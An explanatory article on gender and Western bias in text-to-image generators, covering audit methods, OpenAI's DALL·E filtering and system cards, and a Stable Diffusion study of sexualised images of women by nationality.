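# Gender and Western bias in text-to-image generators: sexualised women, food, cities and classrooms

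## How image generators fill in what a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which was released openly so that anyone can run and study it. A prompt of five or six words leaves most of the picture unspecified, and the program fills the gaps with patterns from the images it learned from. Since 2022 researchers have found that it often adds women in subordinate jobs, women in revealing clothes that the prompt never mentioned, or North American and European settings. Some of these patterns have been studied much more than others. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covers 36 papers, of which 32 dealt with gender (23 of those with occupations) and only six with geography or culture, and it lists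 only two under sexual or explicit content.

### From prompt to picture

Image generators learn from captioned images from the web. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, for example, learned from the English part of the public dataset LAION-5B, which contains 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. In training, the software adds random noise to an image in small steps until only static remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts from static. The network estimates which part of it is noise, removes a little, and repeats this, typically dozens of times, until an image emerges.

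The prompt steers each of those steps. A text encoder first turns its words into numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned web images to score how well a text and an image match. A random number, the seed, fixes the initial static, so one prompt with 500 seeds gives 500 different pictures. The software never looks up facts about the world. If most training pictures with "flight attendant" in the caption show women, most seeds will produce a picture of a woman for that prompt, though the share of women in the output may differ from the share in the training pictures.

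Commercial products add other steps around this core. Before training, developers filter the data, usually with other classifiers, to keep images rated as attractive or safe for work. OpenAI found that a filter of this kind made bias in DALL·E 2 worse. After the user types a prompt, a language model may rewrite it before the image is generated, usually without showing the user. This prompt revision can reduce bias or introduce stereotypes of its own. An output filter may then block the finished picture. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) called text-to-image generators "systems" instead of "models" because so many components contribute to the image that it is hard to tell which one caused a given result. It described the biases of safety filters and prompt enhancement as poorly understood and largely undocumented. Some newer products generate the picture inside a general-purpose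 language model instead of a separate network, but they also learn from captioned images and must fill in what a prompt leaves out.

### One prompt and its gaps

The prompt "a flight attendant at work" specifies one person, their occupation and that they are on duty. The image generator must supply the person's gender, age, skin colour, build, pose and expression, as well as the cut of the uniform. It must also determine the setting, such as a cabin or a departure gate, along with the airline, the country, the passengers, the light source and whether the image looks like a photograph.

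In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) describe several kinds of detail that prompts leave out. Some details go unmentioned because they are normal, such as the fact that a person is clothed. Some objects are implied, such as whatever a monkey is using to cut a cake. Other details depend on where the scene is set. "A man counting money in a car" doesn't specify the banknotes, the licence plate or the side the steering wheel is on, all of which vary by country. What counts as breakfast also varies by place. They warn that a program filling in such details may perpetuate social stereotypes.

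A generator's default is what it shows when the prompt leaves a feature unstated. For flight attendants, the default is a woman. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) cites earlier work by Federico Bianchi and colleagues in which every flight attendant that Stable Diffusion generated looked female, and contrasts this with a "marginal majority" of women in the real job. Women made up 74.1% of American flight attendants in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is more than a marginal majority, but the images still left out the men who make up the other quarter.

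### Four terms that describe different things

A set of images has a gender skew when its share of women or men differs from a stated baseline. If the flight-attendant prompt returns 100 pictures of women in ordinary uniforms, aboard airlines from all over the world, the set has a gender skew but no sexualisation or Western default.

Sexualisation means depicting a person through revealing dress, pose or emphasis on body parts when the prompt did not ask for it. It can occur even when a generator shows as many women as men, for example in a set of 50 men and 50 women where only the women's shirts are half unbuttoned. Writers on the subject often merge claims about how many women appear with claims about how they are depicted, but counting the women does not show whether they are sexualised.

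A Western default is the tendency to show North American or European people, objects and places when the prompt names no place. For example, a generator asked for flight attendants might show equal numbers of men and women, all soberly dressed, but place them all in what looks like an American airline's cabin. Prompts that name a country lead to a different problem, cultural flattening, which reduces a culture to a few markers that appear whatever the subject. For example, a generator might put beadwork on every Kenyan flight attendant.

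Representational harm is harm from how pictures portray a group, rather than from the denial of a job, a loan or a service. Identifying it requires a judgement about effects, so counts alone can't establish it. An international set of pictures could be balanced by gender and show everyone plainly dressed, but always have dark-skinned crew collecting the rubbish and light-skinned crew greeting the passengers. Most people would object to that set even though it has none of the other three faults. A set with 55 women in 100 departs from parity but probably hurts nobody. Portrayal can also lead to more tangible harm. Wan and colleagues mention the use of generators to sketch crime suspects, where a stereotyped face might help convict the wrong person.

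### How an audit works

The same prompt might give a different picture with another seed, so auditors generate many images per prompt, code each for the feature they care about, and compare the tally with a baseline. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, ran four prompts for each of 62 occupations through Stable Diffusion 500 times each, for a total of 124,000 images. They kept images in which a face detector found a single face, had CLIP classify the face as male or female, and dropped every case where CLIP's probability was below 0.9. Seven people then coded 200 of the training and generated images by eye, and CLIP agreed with their majority vote 98% of the time. This human check matters because Stable Diffusion contains CLIP's text encoder, so the two may share errors.

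Other teams use human coders throughout, or models that answer questions about an image. Luccioni and colleagues had software write captions for generated pictures of 146 occupations, then counted the gendered words. Of the DALL·E 2 captions that mentioned a gender, about 20% mentioned a woman, whereas women make up 47% of workers in those occupations on average, according to US labour statistics. To measure sexualisation, researchers usually use an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, a program that estimates how likely an image is to be sexual. These classifiers also make mistakes.

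In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) made 134 Midjourney pictures without specifying a gender, using two wordings for each of 67 occupations and making one picture per wording. Of these pictures, 73.9% showed men. This is reasonable evidence about Midjourney's tendency across occupations, but one picture per wording is too few to estimate a rate for any single occupation. For example, when the prompt named the job, the only picture of a flight attendant showed a woman.

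The wording of a prompt also affects the gender balance a good deal. In the same experiment, men appeared in 82.1% of images when the prompt named the job ("portrait of a doctor") and in 65.7% when it described the role ("someone who helps people in hospital"). Seshadri and colleagues found a much larger difference with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produced 9.4% women for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65.1% for "A photo of an attorney at work". An audit that used only one of these attorney prompts would have found either a strong skew towards men or a moderate skew towards women.

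### Choosing a baseline

Pilots were among the 62 occupations. For the prompt "A photo of a pilot at work", Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women in 15.9% of the images that passed the filters.

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Verdict on 16 women in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | Strong skew towards men |
| US pilots and flight engineers, 2025 | 7.0% | Skew towards women, at more than twice their real share |
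| Training images with "pilot" in the caption | 30.4% | Skew towards men, at about half the training share of women |

The verdicts differ because each baseline measures something different. Parity is a standard for what pictures ought to show, and an auditor can apply it without knowing anything about aviation. Labour statistics can be used to check whether the pictures match a workforce. Comparing the pictures with the training data helps to find the cause, because it shows whether the model reproduced an existing imbalance or increased it. Sampling error does not explain the disagreement. With 16 women in 100 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 24%, and all three baselines lie outside it.

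Output more skewed than the training data or the real-world figures is bias amplification. To measure it, Seshadri and colleagues take the distance of the generated share of women from 50 and subtract the distance of the training share from 50:

amplification = |generated − 50| − |training − 50|

For the pilots this gives 34.1 − 19.6, or 14.5 percentage points of amplification. Using the labour figure instead of the training figure gives 34.1 − 43.0, or −8.9, so by that measure the same pictures reduce the bias. The oddity is clearer in version 1.5 of the model, which drew women in 7.5% of its pilots at work. That is almost exactly their share of the real workforce, but much further from their share of the training data.

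Each baseline also involves choices. An auditor who uses labour statistics has to decide which country's figures to use, or whether to use global ones. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated images with labour data for 75 professions. In stereotypically male jobs, the share of men in the images was 11.94 percentage points above the US figures but only 8.48 points above the global ones. Choosing a baseline for Western default is harder, because no official table gives the correct share of generated kitchens or streets that should come from each country. An auditor has to decide whether to weight countries equally, by population or in some other way.

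How much a generator appears to amplify the gender bias in its training data depends on which training images it is compared with. Seshadri and colleagues first measured an amplification of 12.57 points, averaged over occupations and prompts. But people who caption photographs tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics contained an explicit gender word or name, against 30% for male mechanics. A test prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" contains neither, so the fair comparison is with images whose captions also contain neither. Using only those images cut the measured amplification to 8.66 points. Keeping only those whose captions were closest in wording to the prompts cut it to 4.35, and when the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68.

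Most of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion therefore came from the mismatch between the texts. The model largely reproduced the imbalance in the training pictures that resembled the request, so users still get unbalanced pictures. Some amplification remained for all four prompts, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" a worker to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" one, though it was not statistically significant for two of them. CLIP's encoder may account for part of it, but the researchers could not isolate its contribution because its training data are not public.

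### Coding the gender of a person who does not exist

All these tallies depend on a person or a program labelling each figure "woman" or "man". Luccioni and colleagues note that depictions of fictional people have no inherent gender or ethnicity. Coders therefore record perceived gender, the gender viewers would read from the face, hair, clothes and setting.

Many transgender and critical scholars object to software that assigns gender from appearance. As Dong and Wang (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, these scholars argue that it treats gender as something other people can read off a body, which overrides a person's own account. They also argue that it reinforces the norms it relies on, such as the link between long hair and women, and that its labels usually allow only two answers. The last objection applies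 directly to image audits. A rule that discards every face below 0.9 certainty throws out the androgynous ones, and only six of the 36 papers surveyed by Wan and colleagues looked beyond two genders.

Dong and Wang accept the objection but still defend some of the measurements. They argue that a generated figure has no gender identity, only a perceived gender, so coding it misgenders nobody. They conclude that counts of perceived gender can validly measure what the writer Julia Serano calls traditional sexism, the ranking of men and masculinity above women and femininity. The counts are unsuited to measuring what she calls oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, and the coding still helps to entrench those norms. Dong and Wang therefore want researchers to limit their claims to perceived gender in a particular setting, report only aggregates, and use a classifier's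 continuous scores instead of forcing each image into a category.

Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid gender labels. They generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that specified combinations of gender and ethnicity, grouped the images into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and checked which clusters the pictures of each occupation fell into. Dong and Wang think this avoids some of the harm but doubt that any method can avoid prediction entirely, because an auditor who treats a cluster, or long hair, as a sign of womanhood is still predicting gender. Their defence seems good enough for the claim that a prompt yields pictures most viewers would take to be of women, but it doesn't support claims about nonbinary people, because a code with two categories cannot record them.

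## OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and the prompts "assistant" and "flight attendant"

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a small number of researchers and industry practitioners on 6 April 2022 (Offert and Phan, *A Sign That Spells*, 2022). At the same time, it published "Risks and Limitations", which described the stereotypes that its staff and invited testers had found. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), there were 23 outside testers, and about 400 people had access that spring.

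Two findings about DALL·E 2 date from those first weeks: it returned pictures of women for the prompts "personal assistant" and "flight attendant", and it sexualised women. The findings come from different sources, and the evidence for the first is better.

### What the prompts returned

For "CEO", DALL·E 2 returned only white-passing men in business suits, and for "nurse" and "personal assistant" it returned women, according to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*. "A builder" gave only men and "a flight attendant" only women, according to America's Black Holocaust Museum's *No quick fix*, a reposted news article. Vox printed the document's pictures of lawyers next to its pictures of a flight attendant as examples of gender and racial bias. None of these accounts gives a result for "assistant" alone, which could mean a laboratory or shop assistant as well as a secretarial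 one.

The press reports mostly describe the same document, so most of them are not independent confirmations. The Intercept (2023) attributed the flight attendant and builder results to users who tried the first DALL·E, but OpenAI had published the same two prompts, with the same outcomes, as examples for DALL·E 2 a year earlier. The Intercept was probably describing OpenAI's finding and misattributing it.

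None of the reports gives the number of pictures behind "only women". DALL·E 2 returned four pictures per request. If it had drawn women in proportion to their share of the job in the United States, 74.1%, about 30% of requests would still have come back all female (0.741⁴ = 0.30). Four pictures therefore aren't enough to tell a generator that always shows women from one that matches the workforce. But OpenAI had seen many more pictures than it printed and had no obvious motive to make its own product look worse, so the direction of the skew is well supported, though its size is unknown.

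A WIRED article of May 2022, reprinted in part by Machine Learning Times, reported that early tests by OpenAI and its outside testers found that DALL·E 2 leans towards white men by default, "overly sexualizes images of women" and reinforces racial stereotypes. The article did not link the sexualised images to any prompt or say how common they were.

OpenAI's risk document, as quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *The Freudian CLIP*, called the problem "spurious content". It defined this as explicit or suggestive content that appears when the prompt is neither explicit nor suggestive and shows no intent to get such content. This comes close to the definition of sexualisation, though it also covers other surprises, such as real guns in response to a request for toys. To show how hard it was to separate innocent prompts from sly ones, OpenAI used two examples that don't involve occupations, contrasting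 "A person eating an eggplant" with a prompt about a woman putting a whole eggplant into her mouth.

According to these accounts, DALL·E 2 produced images of women for the prompts "personal assistant" and "flight attendant". Testers also said, without giving figures, that it tended to sexualise women in general. Some of the assistants and flight attendants may have been sexualised, but this is not reported in any of these accounts.

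### Western people and settings

OpenAI's document also reported that DALL·E 2 tended to show white people and Western surroundings when a prompt was unspecific, according to a summary by TOPBOTS. The GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI* describes how DALL·E responded to the word "wedding" alone with a bride in white and a groom in a tuxedo, and to "holiday" with Christmas. Casual and business clothes also followed Western standards. GDELT illustrated these patterns with a selection of pictures, which show that the Western default existed but not how often it appeared.

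The testers may have missed some of the bias. TOPBOTS notes that OpenAI acknowledged they were predominantly highly educated people from English-speaking, Western countries. Someone who has only been to weddings with white dresses is less likely to report a white dress in a generated wedding image as a bias.

Offert and Phan argue that DALL·E 2 accurately portrayed the whiteness that has historically dominated Western visual culture, so they object to treating such results as errors. They add that documents such as OpenAI's rarely name whiteness as the problem. Their argument seems a fair account of where much of the Western default came from, but it fits gender less well because some of the gender skew came from how OpenAI prepared the data.

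### How a filter for sexual images removed women

OpenAI did not want DALL·E 2 to produce pornography or gore, so it removed such images from the dataset before training. The dataset consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. According to OpenAI's post on the training data, staff first specified what counted as graphic violence or sexual content. They gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, trained classifiers on them, and improved the classifiers by having people label difficult cases. Then they ran the classifiers over the whole dataset.

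OpenAI set the filter threshold to catch nearly all the objectionable images, even if this meant discarding many harmless ones. It reasoned that a model can learn something new later but is hard to make forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the effect, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, an image generator that The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* calls a direct predecessor of DALL·E 2. Both had the same settings, but one learned from the full dataset and the other from the filtered one. As intended, the filtered version generally produced less explicit material when asked for it. But for the nonsexual prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only men.

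To check whether the filters had removed more images of women than of men, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. It could use the captions for this because the classifiers looked only at the images. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. These figures combine the effects of the violence and sexual content filters, so the share due to sexual images alone is unknown.

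OpenAI suspected two causes:

- The original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, even if it contained about as many women as men. A perfectly accurate filter would then still remove more women.
- The classifiers may have been biased, because of how the company built them or how it defined the categories. They would then have removed harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men.

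Later research makes the second cause more plausible. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three widely used NSFW classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even when the women were doing everyday activities. The audit did not cover the classifiers OpenAI had built for itself. But most of the images OpenAI removed were harmless, so even a moderate gender bias in its classifiers' mistakes would matter.

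The filter can't explain the skew towards women in the images of flight attendants and personal assistants, because removing women from the training data should make them rarer in the output. The skew must have come from somewhere else, most likely from the pictures that people post and caption with those job titles.

### Reweighting the images that were left

OpenAI's fix kept the filter but gave more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filter had made scarce. OpenAI gave the example of a dataset with 100 pictures each of cats and dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, 25 dogs and 50 cats remain, and a generator trained on them would draw about two cats for every dog. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures its error on each image. Counting the loss for every dog picture double has the same effect as showing each dog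 twice, so the network trains as if there were 50 of each animal.

With hundreds of millions of varied images, nobody can list every category that needs a correction. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers of images from both. Its answer for an image x gives the weight:

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

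If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the probability for the filtered data is 0.2, and the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one that remains after filtering counts four times.

Like the doubling in the cat-and-dog example, the formula makes each dog picture count twice as much as each cat picture. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered set and 1/3 of the filtered set, so the probability of "unfiltered" for a dog picture is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 of the unfiltered set and 2/3 of the filtered set, so their probability is 3/7 and their weight is (3/7) / (4/7) = 0.75.

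The method only works if this second classifier is fairly crude, so OpenAI did not want it to learn the exact rule that the filters had applied. A classifier that could identify exactly which images the filters kept would give all of them the same weight, and the reweighting would change nothing. That weight would be 0.95, because the filters removed 5% of the images and each remaining one makes up a slightly larger share of the filtered dataset. A cruder classifier recognises only broad types of picture, such as "woman at the beach", and gives a higher weight to the types that have become rarer. OpenAI kept the classifier crude by building it from a small CLIP model with a single simple layer added.

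After reweighting, the 14% and 6% reductions became 1% and −1%, the latter being a slight increase. OpenAI's post is inconsistent about which of the two figures is for "woman" and which is for "man", but either way the gap between the words shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. When OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the new weights, its output on the known problem prompts also moved much closer to that of the unfiltered model, though OpenAI gave no counts of men and women.

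Reweighting was meant to undo only the bias that the filter had added. Even the unfiltered model drew more men than women for "a ceo". Reweighting also can't restore the images that the filter removed. If the filter removed nearly all the images of some kind of woman, the few left would get a large weight, and the generator would learn to draw that kind of woman from very few examples.

### Can the filter account for the missing women CEOs?

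OpenAI said the word counts confirmed on a large scale what it had seen in samples from the models. The counts do show a bias in the same direction, but the difference between 14% and 6% is much too small to explain a change from "more men than women" to "almost only men".

Filtering leaves 86% of the "woman" captions and 94% of the "man" captions, so the ratio of women to men falls to 91.5% of its original value (0.86 / 0.94). OpenAI did not publish the share of women among the unfiltered model's CEOs, so the table shows results for several possible shares. These results assume that the model's output follows its training data and that the filter removed women and men who were CEOs at the same rates as other women and men. The last column gives the percentage of women the filter would have to remove for women to fall to 3% of CEOs, if it still removed 6% of men.

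| Women among CEOs before filtering | After the measured cuts | Share of women CEO pictures the filter would have to remove to leave 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37.9% | 96% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 93% |
| 20% | 18.6% | 88% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 74% |

In every row, the measured cuts change the share of women by about two percentage points or less. The same cuts would have to be applied about thirty times in succession to take the share from 30% to 3%, so something else must have contributed.

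The filter may have removed a much larger share of the pictures of businesswomen than of women in general. The 14% is an average over all captions that contain "woman", and it misses the many pictures of female chief executives whose captions give only a name and title. The success of the repair fits this explanation, since the weights depended on the type of picture and could have given extra weight to women in office portraits. But a filter that removed only 5% of all images would have had to discard most of the pictures of women CEOs, which is hard to believe unless there were very few of them.

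The generator may also have exaggerated the imbalance. Such programs often use sampling methods that push each picture towards what is most typical of the prompt, which could turn a majority of men into almost all men. But this would explain the difference between the two GLIDE models only if the method enormously magnified a small change in the data.

Chance and selection could account for some of it. OpenAI did not report how many CEO pictures it compared. If the filtered model's true share of women was 28%, a set of ten pictures would contain at most one woman about 18% of the time. OpenAI also chose "a ceo" to illustrate a problem, and people who look through many prompts for an illustration tend to pick the one with the largest difference. The experiment is good evidence that filtering sexual images can make women rarer in ordinary pictures, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

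### DALL·E 3 and suggestive pictures nobody asked for

In July 2022 OpenAI introduced a technique to diversify the people in DALL·E 2's pictures when a prompt did not specify race or gender (*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*). OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes looser general filters on sexual and violent training images, with narrower filters added for specific categories such as graphic sexualisation. OpenAI said it made this change to enlarge the training set and reduce bias against generating women. It again attributed the loss of women to sexualised web images and possible bias in the classifiers. It did not repeat the word counts or the "a ceo" comparison, so the benefit of the looser filters is unknown.

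The card also has much more on sexualisation than the 2022 accounts. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts. This happened with both men and women but was particularly noticeable with women. One prompt asked for a woman called Sarah with her mouth wide open and her arms folded near her chest, as if shocked. Another described "an individual" enjoying a picnic in a park, and a third had two men chasing a woman as she ran away. OpenAI wrote that image generators tend to objectify and sexualise people unless developers take care to prevent it.

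In the card, OpenAI itself reports sexualisation as defined here and gives the prompts. The picnic prompt is the strongest evidence of the three because it doesn't mention gender, bodies or clothing. None of the prompts includes an occupation, so the card adds no evidence about assistants or flight attendants.

To reduce the problem, OpenAI ran every finished picture through a classifier for "racy" content. If the classifier flagged a picture, the system generated it again, using the classifier during denoising to steer away from whatever had triggered it. At launch, 0.7% of prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive images still produced them. OpenAI did not give the rate before the fix, the number of prompts or separate figures for women and men. Since the prompts were deliberately difficult, the rate for everyday requests was probably lower.

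The method relies on the racy classifier, which could have the same bias as the earlier filters. On one test set the final version caught 88.1% of the racy images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others, down from 22.3% for the first version. The card has no breakdown of the false alarms by gender. If they mainly involved women, as in the audit by Leu and colleagues, the system would have steered more women than men away from ordinary clothes or poses.

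OpenAI addresses the Western default in only one sentence of the card, where it mentions a tendency toward taking a "Western point-of-view" but gives no measurement of it. The company also wrote that the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were disproportionately white, female and young by default, and that these biases resembled those of DALL·E 2. This seems inconsistent with reports from 2022 that DALL·E 2 tended to show white men.

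### The tables of March 2025

The next major card, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), included counts. It covers the image generation built into GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI tested this system and DALL·E 3 with prompts that didn't specify people's features, such as "a happy person", "a doctor" or a request for three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and recorded the gender, race and skin tone of the people in the pictures.

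| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, when the prompt asked for one person | 86% | 79% |
| One-person prompts that gave both men and women in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Men, when the prompt asked for a group | 61% | 56% |
| White people, when the prompt asked for one person | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin, when the prompt asked for one person | 90% | 59% |

The newer system was less skewed on every measure, though still far from balanced. For 54% of the one-person prompts, all 20 pictures from 4o showed the same gender (second row). If every prompt had produced the overall mix of 79% men and 21% women, this would have happened for only about 1% of them (0.79²⁰ = 0.009). So the women must have been concentrated in certain prompts, while most of the others produced only men.

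OpenAI's other measure, Shannon entropy, points the same way. For a prompt that returns a share p of men, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This score is 0 when all the pictures show one gender and 1 when they are evenly split. If every prompt produced 79% men, the score would be 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27 for 4o and 0.17 for DALL·E 3. Individual prompts therefore tended to produce mostly one gender, as in the 2022 examples, where builders were men and flight attendants were women. The card does not list results for individual prompts, so it is unclear whether flight attendants were still always women. Later researchers have counted women and men by occupation in newer models.

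The figure of 86% men for DALL·E 3 seems to contradict the 2023 card, in which OpenAI described the same generator's people as disproportionately female. The most likely explanation is that the prompts differed. The 2023 finding drew on images from a trial in which early users asked for whatever they liked, which may well have included a lot of women. The 2025 test used a fixed list of vague prompts, at least some of them about jobs that generators tend to give to men. Between the trial and the launch, OpenAI had also changed how ChatGPT reworded prompts. The 2025 figures are better evidence about defaults, because the company controlled what the prompts left out, but they do not show what users typically saw.

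The 2025 card has no test for unrequested sexualisation. OpenAI did test erotic content, with 364 prompts from human testers and 927 generated automatically, but only to measure whether the system blocked images that broke the rules and allowed those that didn't. An image of a flight attendant in a tight, low-cut uniform would probably break no rule, so this kind of test would count allowing it as correct.

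The tables also show the Western default only in part, since they include counts of white faces but not of Western kitchens, streets or wedding dresses. OpenAI did write that it eventually wanted vague prompts to produce images better suited to the user's location. In another test, it checked whether the generator kept people's expected appearance for prompts such as "The founding fathers", where variety would be historically wrong. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o 97%. The example prompts included "A stereotypical Indian person", for which OpenAI also expected no variation. This is a reasonable test of following instructions, but a high score on such a prompt means that the generator reliably reproduces the stereotype.

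### The cards of 2026

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, omit the earlier bias tables and report no measure of gender, race or cultural setting. Both focus on whether people can get the system to produce forbidden images.

For Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged 22.0% of them to be violations, and the safety checks caught all but 27 of those. The September card divides the results by type of violation. With prompts meant to produce sexual images, the main version of Images 2.5 let through 0.52% of violating images, a smaller version 1.04%, and Images 2.0 2.07%. These percentages fit one, two and four failures in a set of 193 prompts, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences in images that got through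 was statistically significant.

The 0.52% also can't be compared with the 0.7% for DALL·E 3, because the 2023 test used innocent prompts that might produce suggestive pictures by accident, while the 2026 tests used prompts from people trying to get such pictures. A generator that always drew flight attendants as women in revealing uniforms could therefore score the same on the 2026 tests as one that never did.

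## Stable Diffusion's sexualised images of women by nationality

Stable Diffusion is openly available, so outside researchers have been able to measure how often an ordinary request for a picture of a woman returns a sexualised one. OpenAI's system cards do not include this measure. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, generated pictures of women from 27 countries with prompts that differed only in the name of the country. The pictures of women from Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico were far more sexualised than those of women from Britain or Japan.

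Ghosh and Caliskan set out to learn whom Stable Diffusion draws when asked for "a person", and they noticed the sexualised pictures because the software had blocked some of them.

### The default person

The study used Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest open version, and 136 prompts. The base prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and three others asked for a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender. The remaining 132 added one of six continents or 27 countries to these four, as in "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru". Ghosh and Caliskan generated 50 pictures per prompt, 6,800 in all, with random seeds, and did not rerun any prompt.

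To compare the pictures from two prompts, they had CLIP convert each picture into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of pictures:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In this study, a score near 1 means CLIP represents two pictures in almost the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The study compares each of 50 pictures with each of 50 others and reports the average of the 2,500 scores.

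The pictures of "a person" were most similar to those of "a man" (0.64), followed by "a woman" (0.59) and "a person of nonbinary gender" (0.41). These numbers are similarity scores, not percentages of people. The gap between the scores for "a man" and "a woman" is small, and for Mexico, Egypt and Bangladesh the pictures of "a person" were closer to those of women.

Geography made a much larger difference than gender. "A person" scored 0.71 with "a person from Europe", 0.68 with North America, 0.64 with Oceania and 0.49 with Latin America. The abstract gives 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia, but the full table reverses these two figures, and the results section agrees with the table on Africa. Scores for individual countries ranged from 0.77 for the United States to 0.31 for Papua New Guinea. Ghosh and Caliskan also examined the pictures and found light-skinned faces in the default set. The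 evidence for a Western default is therefore stronger than the evidence for a male one, because the gap between Europe and Africa is 0.30 and the gap between men and women is 0.05.

Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person from Oceania" closely resembled its pictures of Australians (similarity score 0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74), but not those of Papua New Guineans (0.31).

Ghosh and Caliskan argue that CLIP is a suitable measure because Stable Diffusion uses it too, though the two may therefore share errors. They also graded pairs of picture sets by eye, from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", and the grades matched the scores closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This check did not cover how sexualised the pictures were.

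### From blocked pictures to "sexy" scores

Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that replaced a picture with a black square if it detected possible sexual content. Ghosh and Caliskan saw some black squares for "a woman" but paid them little attention until they reached women from Latin American countries, Mexico and Egypt, where an average of seven to ten pictures in 50 were black. Elsewhere they report a lower rate for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru together, with 17 of 150 pictures blocked, or fewer than six in 50. In the pictures that passed the filter, American and European women appeared mostly in headshots. The pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women showed more of the body and accentuated the breasts and hips.

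They then ran the pictures through an NSFW classifier, a free program that estimates the probability that an image belongs to each of five categories: pornography, "sexy", pornographic cartoons, other drawings and neutral. "Sexy" covers sexually explicit images that are not pornographic. The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for men, 0.06 for "a person", 0.10 for people of nonbinary gender, 0.26 for women and 0.63 for Latin American women.

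The paper gives both scores for women from 11 of the 27 countries:

| Country | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

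One passage gives the score for British women as 0.11 instead of 0.16. The 0.16 figure is more likely to be right, since it appears in the table, in the introduction and under the sample pictures. The score for Venezuelan women is several times as high as either figure.

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that Stable Diffusion sexualises women of colour, in particular Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women, but their scores support a narrower claim. Egyptian women scored lower than American women, and Ethiopian and Japanese women scored lower than British women. The study counts a picture as NSFW if its "sexy" score is higher than its "neutral" score. Only the average scores for the four Latin American countries, including Mexico, meet that test. The claim about Indian and Egyptian women rests mainly on what the researchers saw in the pictures, and they did not publish a count.

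Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. For 50 scores between 0 and 1 with an average of m, the standard error of that average is at most about √(m(1 − m)/50). This limit is 0.06 for Venezuela and 0.05 for the UK, so the gap of 0.61 between the two countries' averages is more than seven times its standard error. The gap of 0.07 between India and the United States is smaller than its maximum standard error of about 0.10 and could easily be due to chance.

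An image's five probabilities should add up to 1, so the table's averages for two of the categories can't total more than 1. Yet Colombia's two averages add up to 1.24, and in eight of the 11 rows the sum exceeds 1 by more than rounding can explain. The paper also describes each average as covering 2,500 values, although 50 pictures should give only 50 scores. Something probably went wrong in the calculation or the reporting. Only a large error would reverse the order of Venezuela and the UK, but the averages shouldn't be trusted to the second decimal place.

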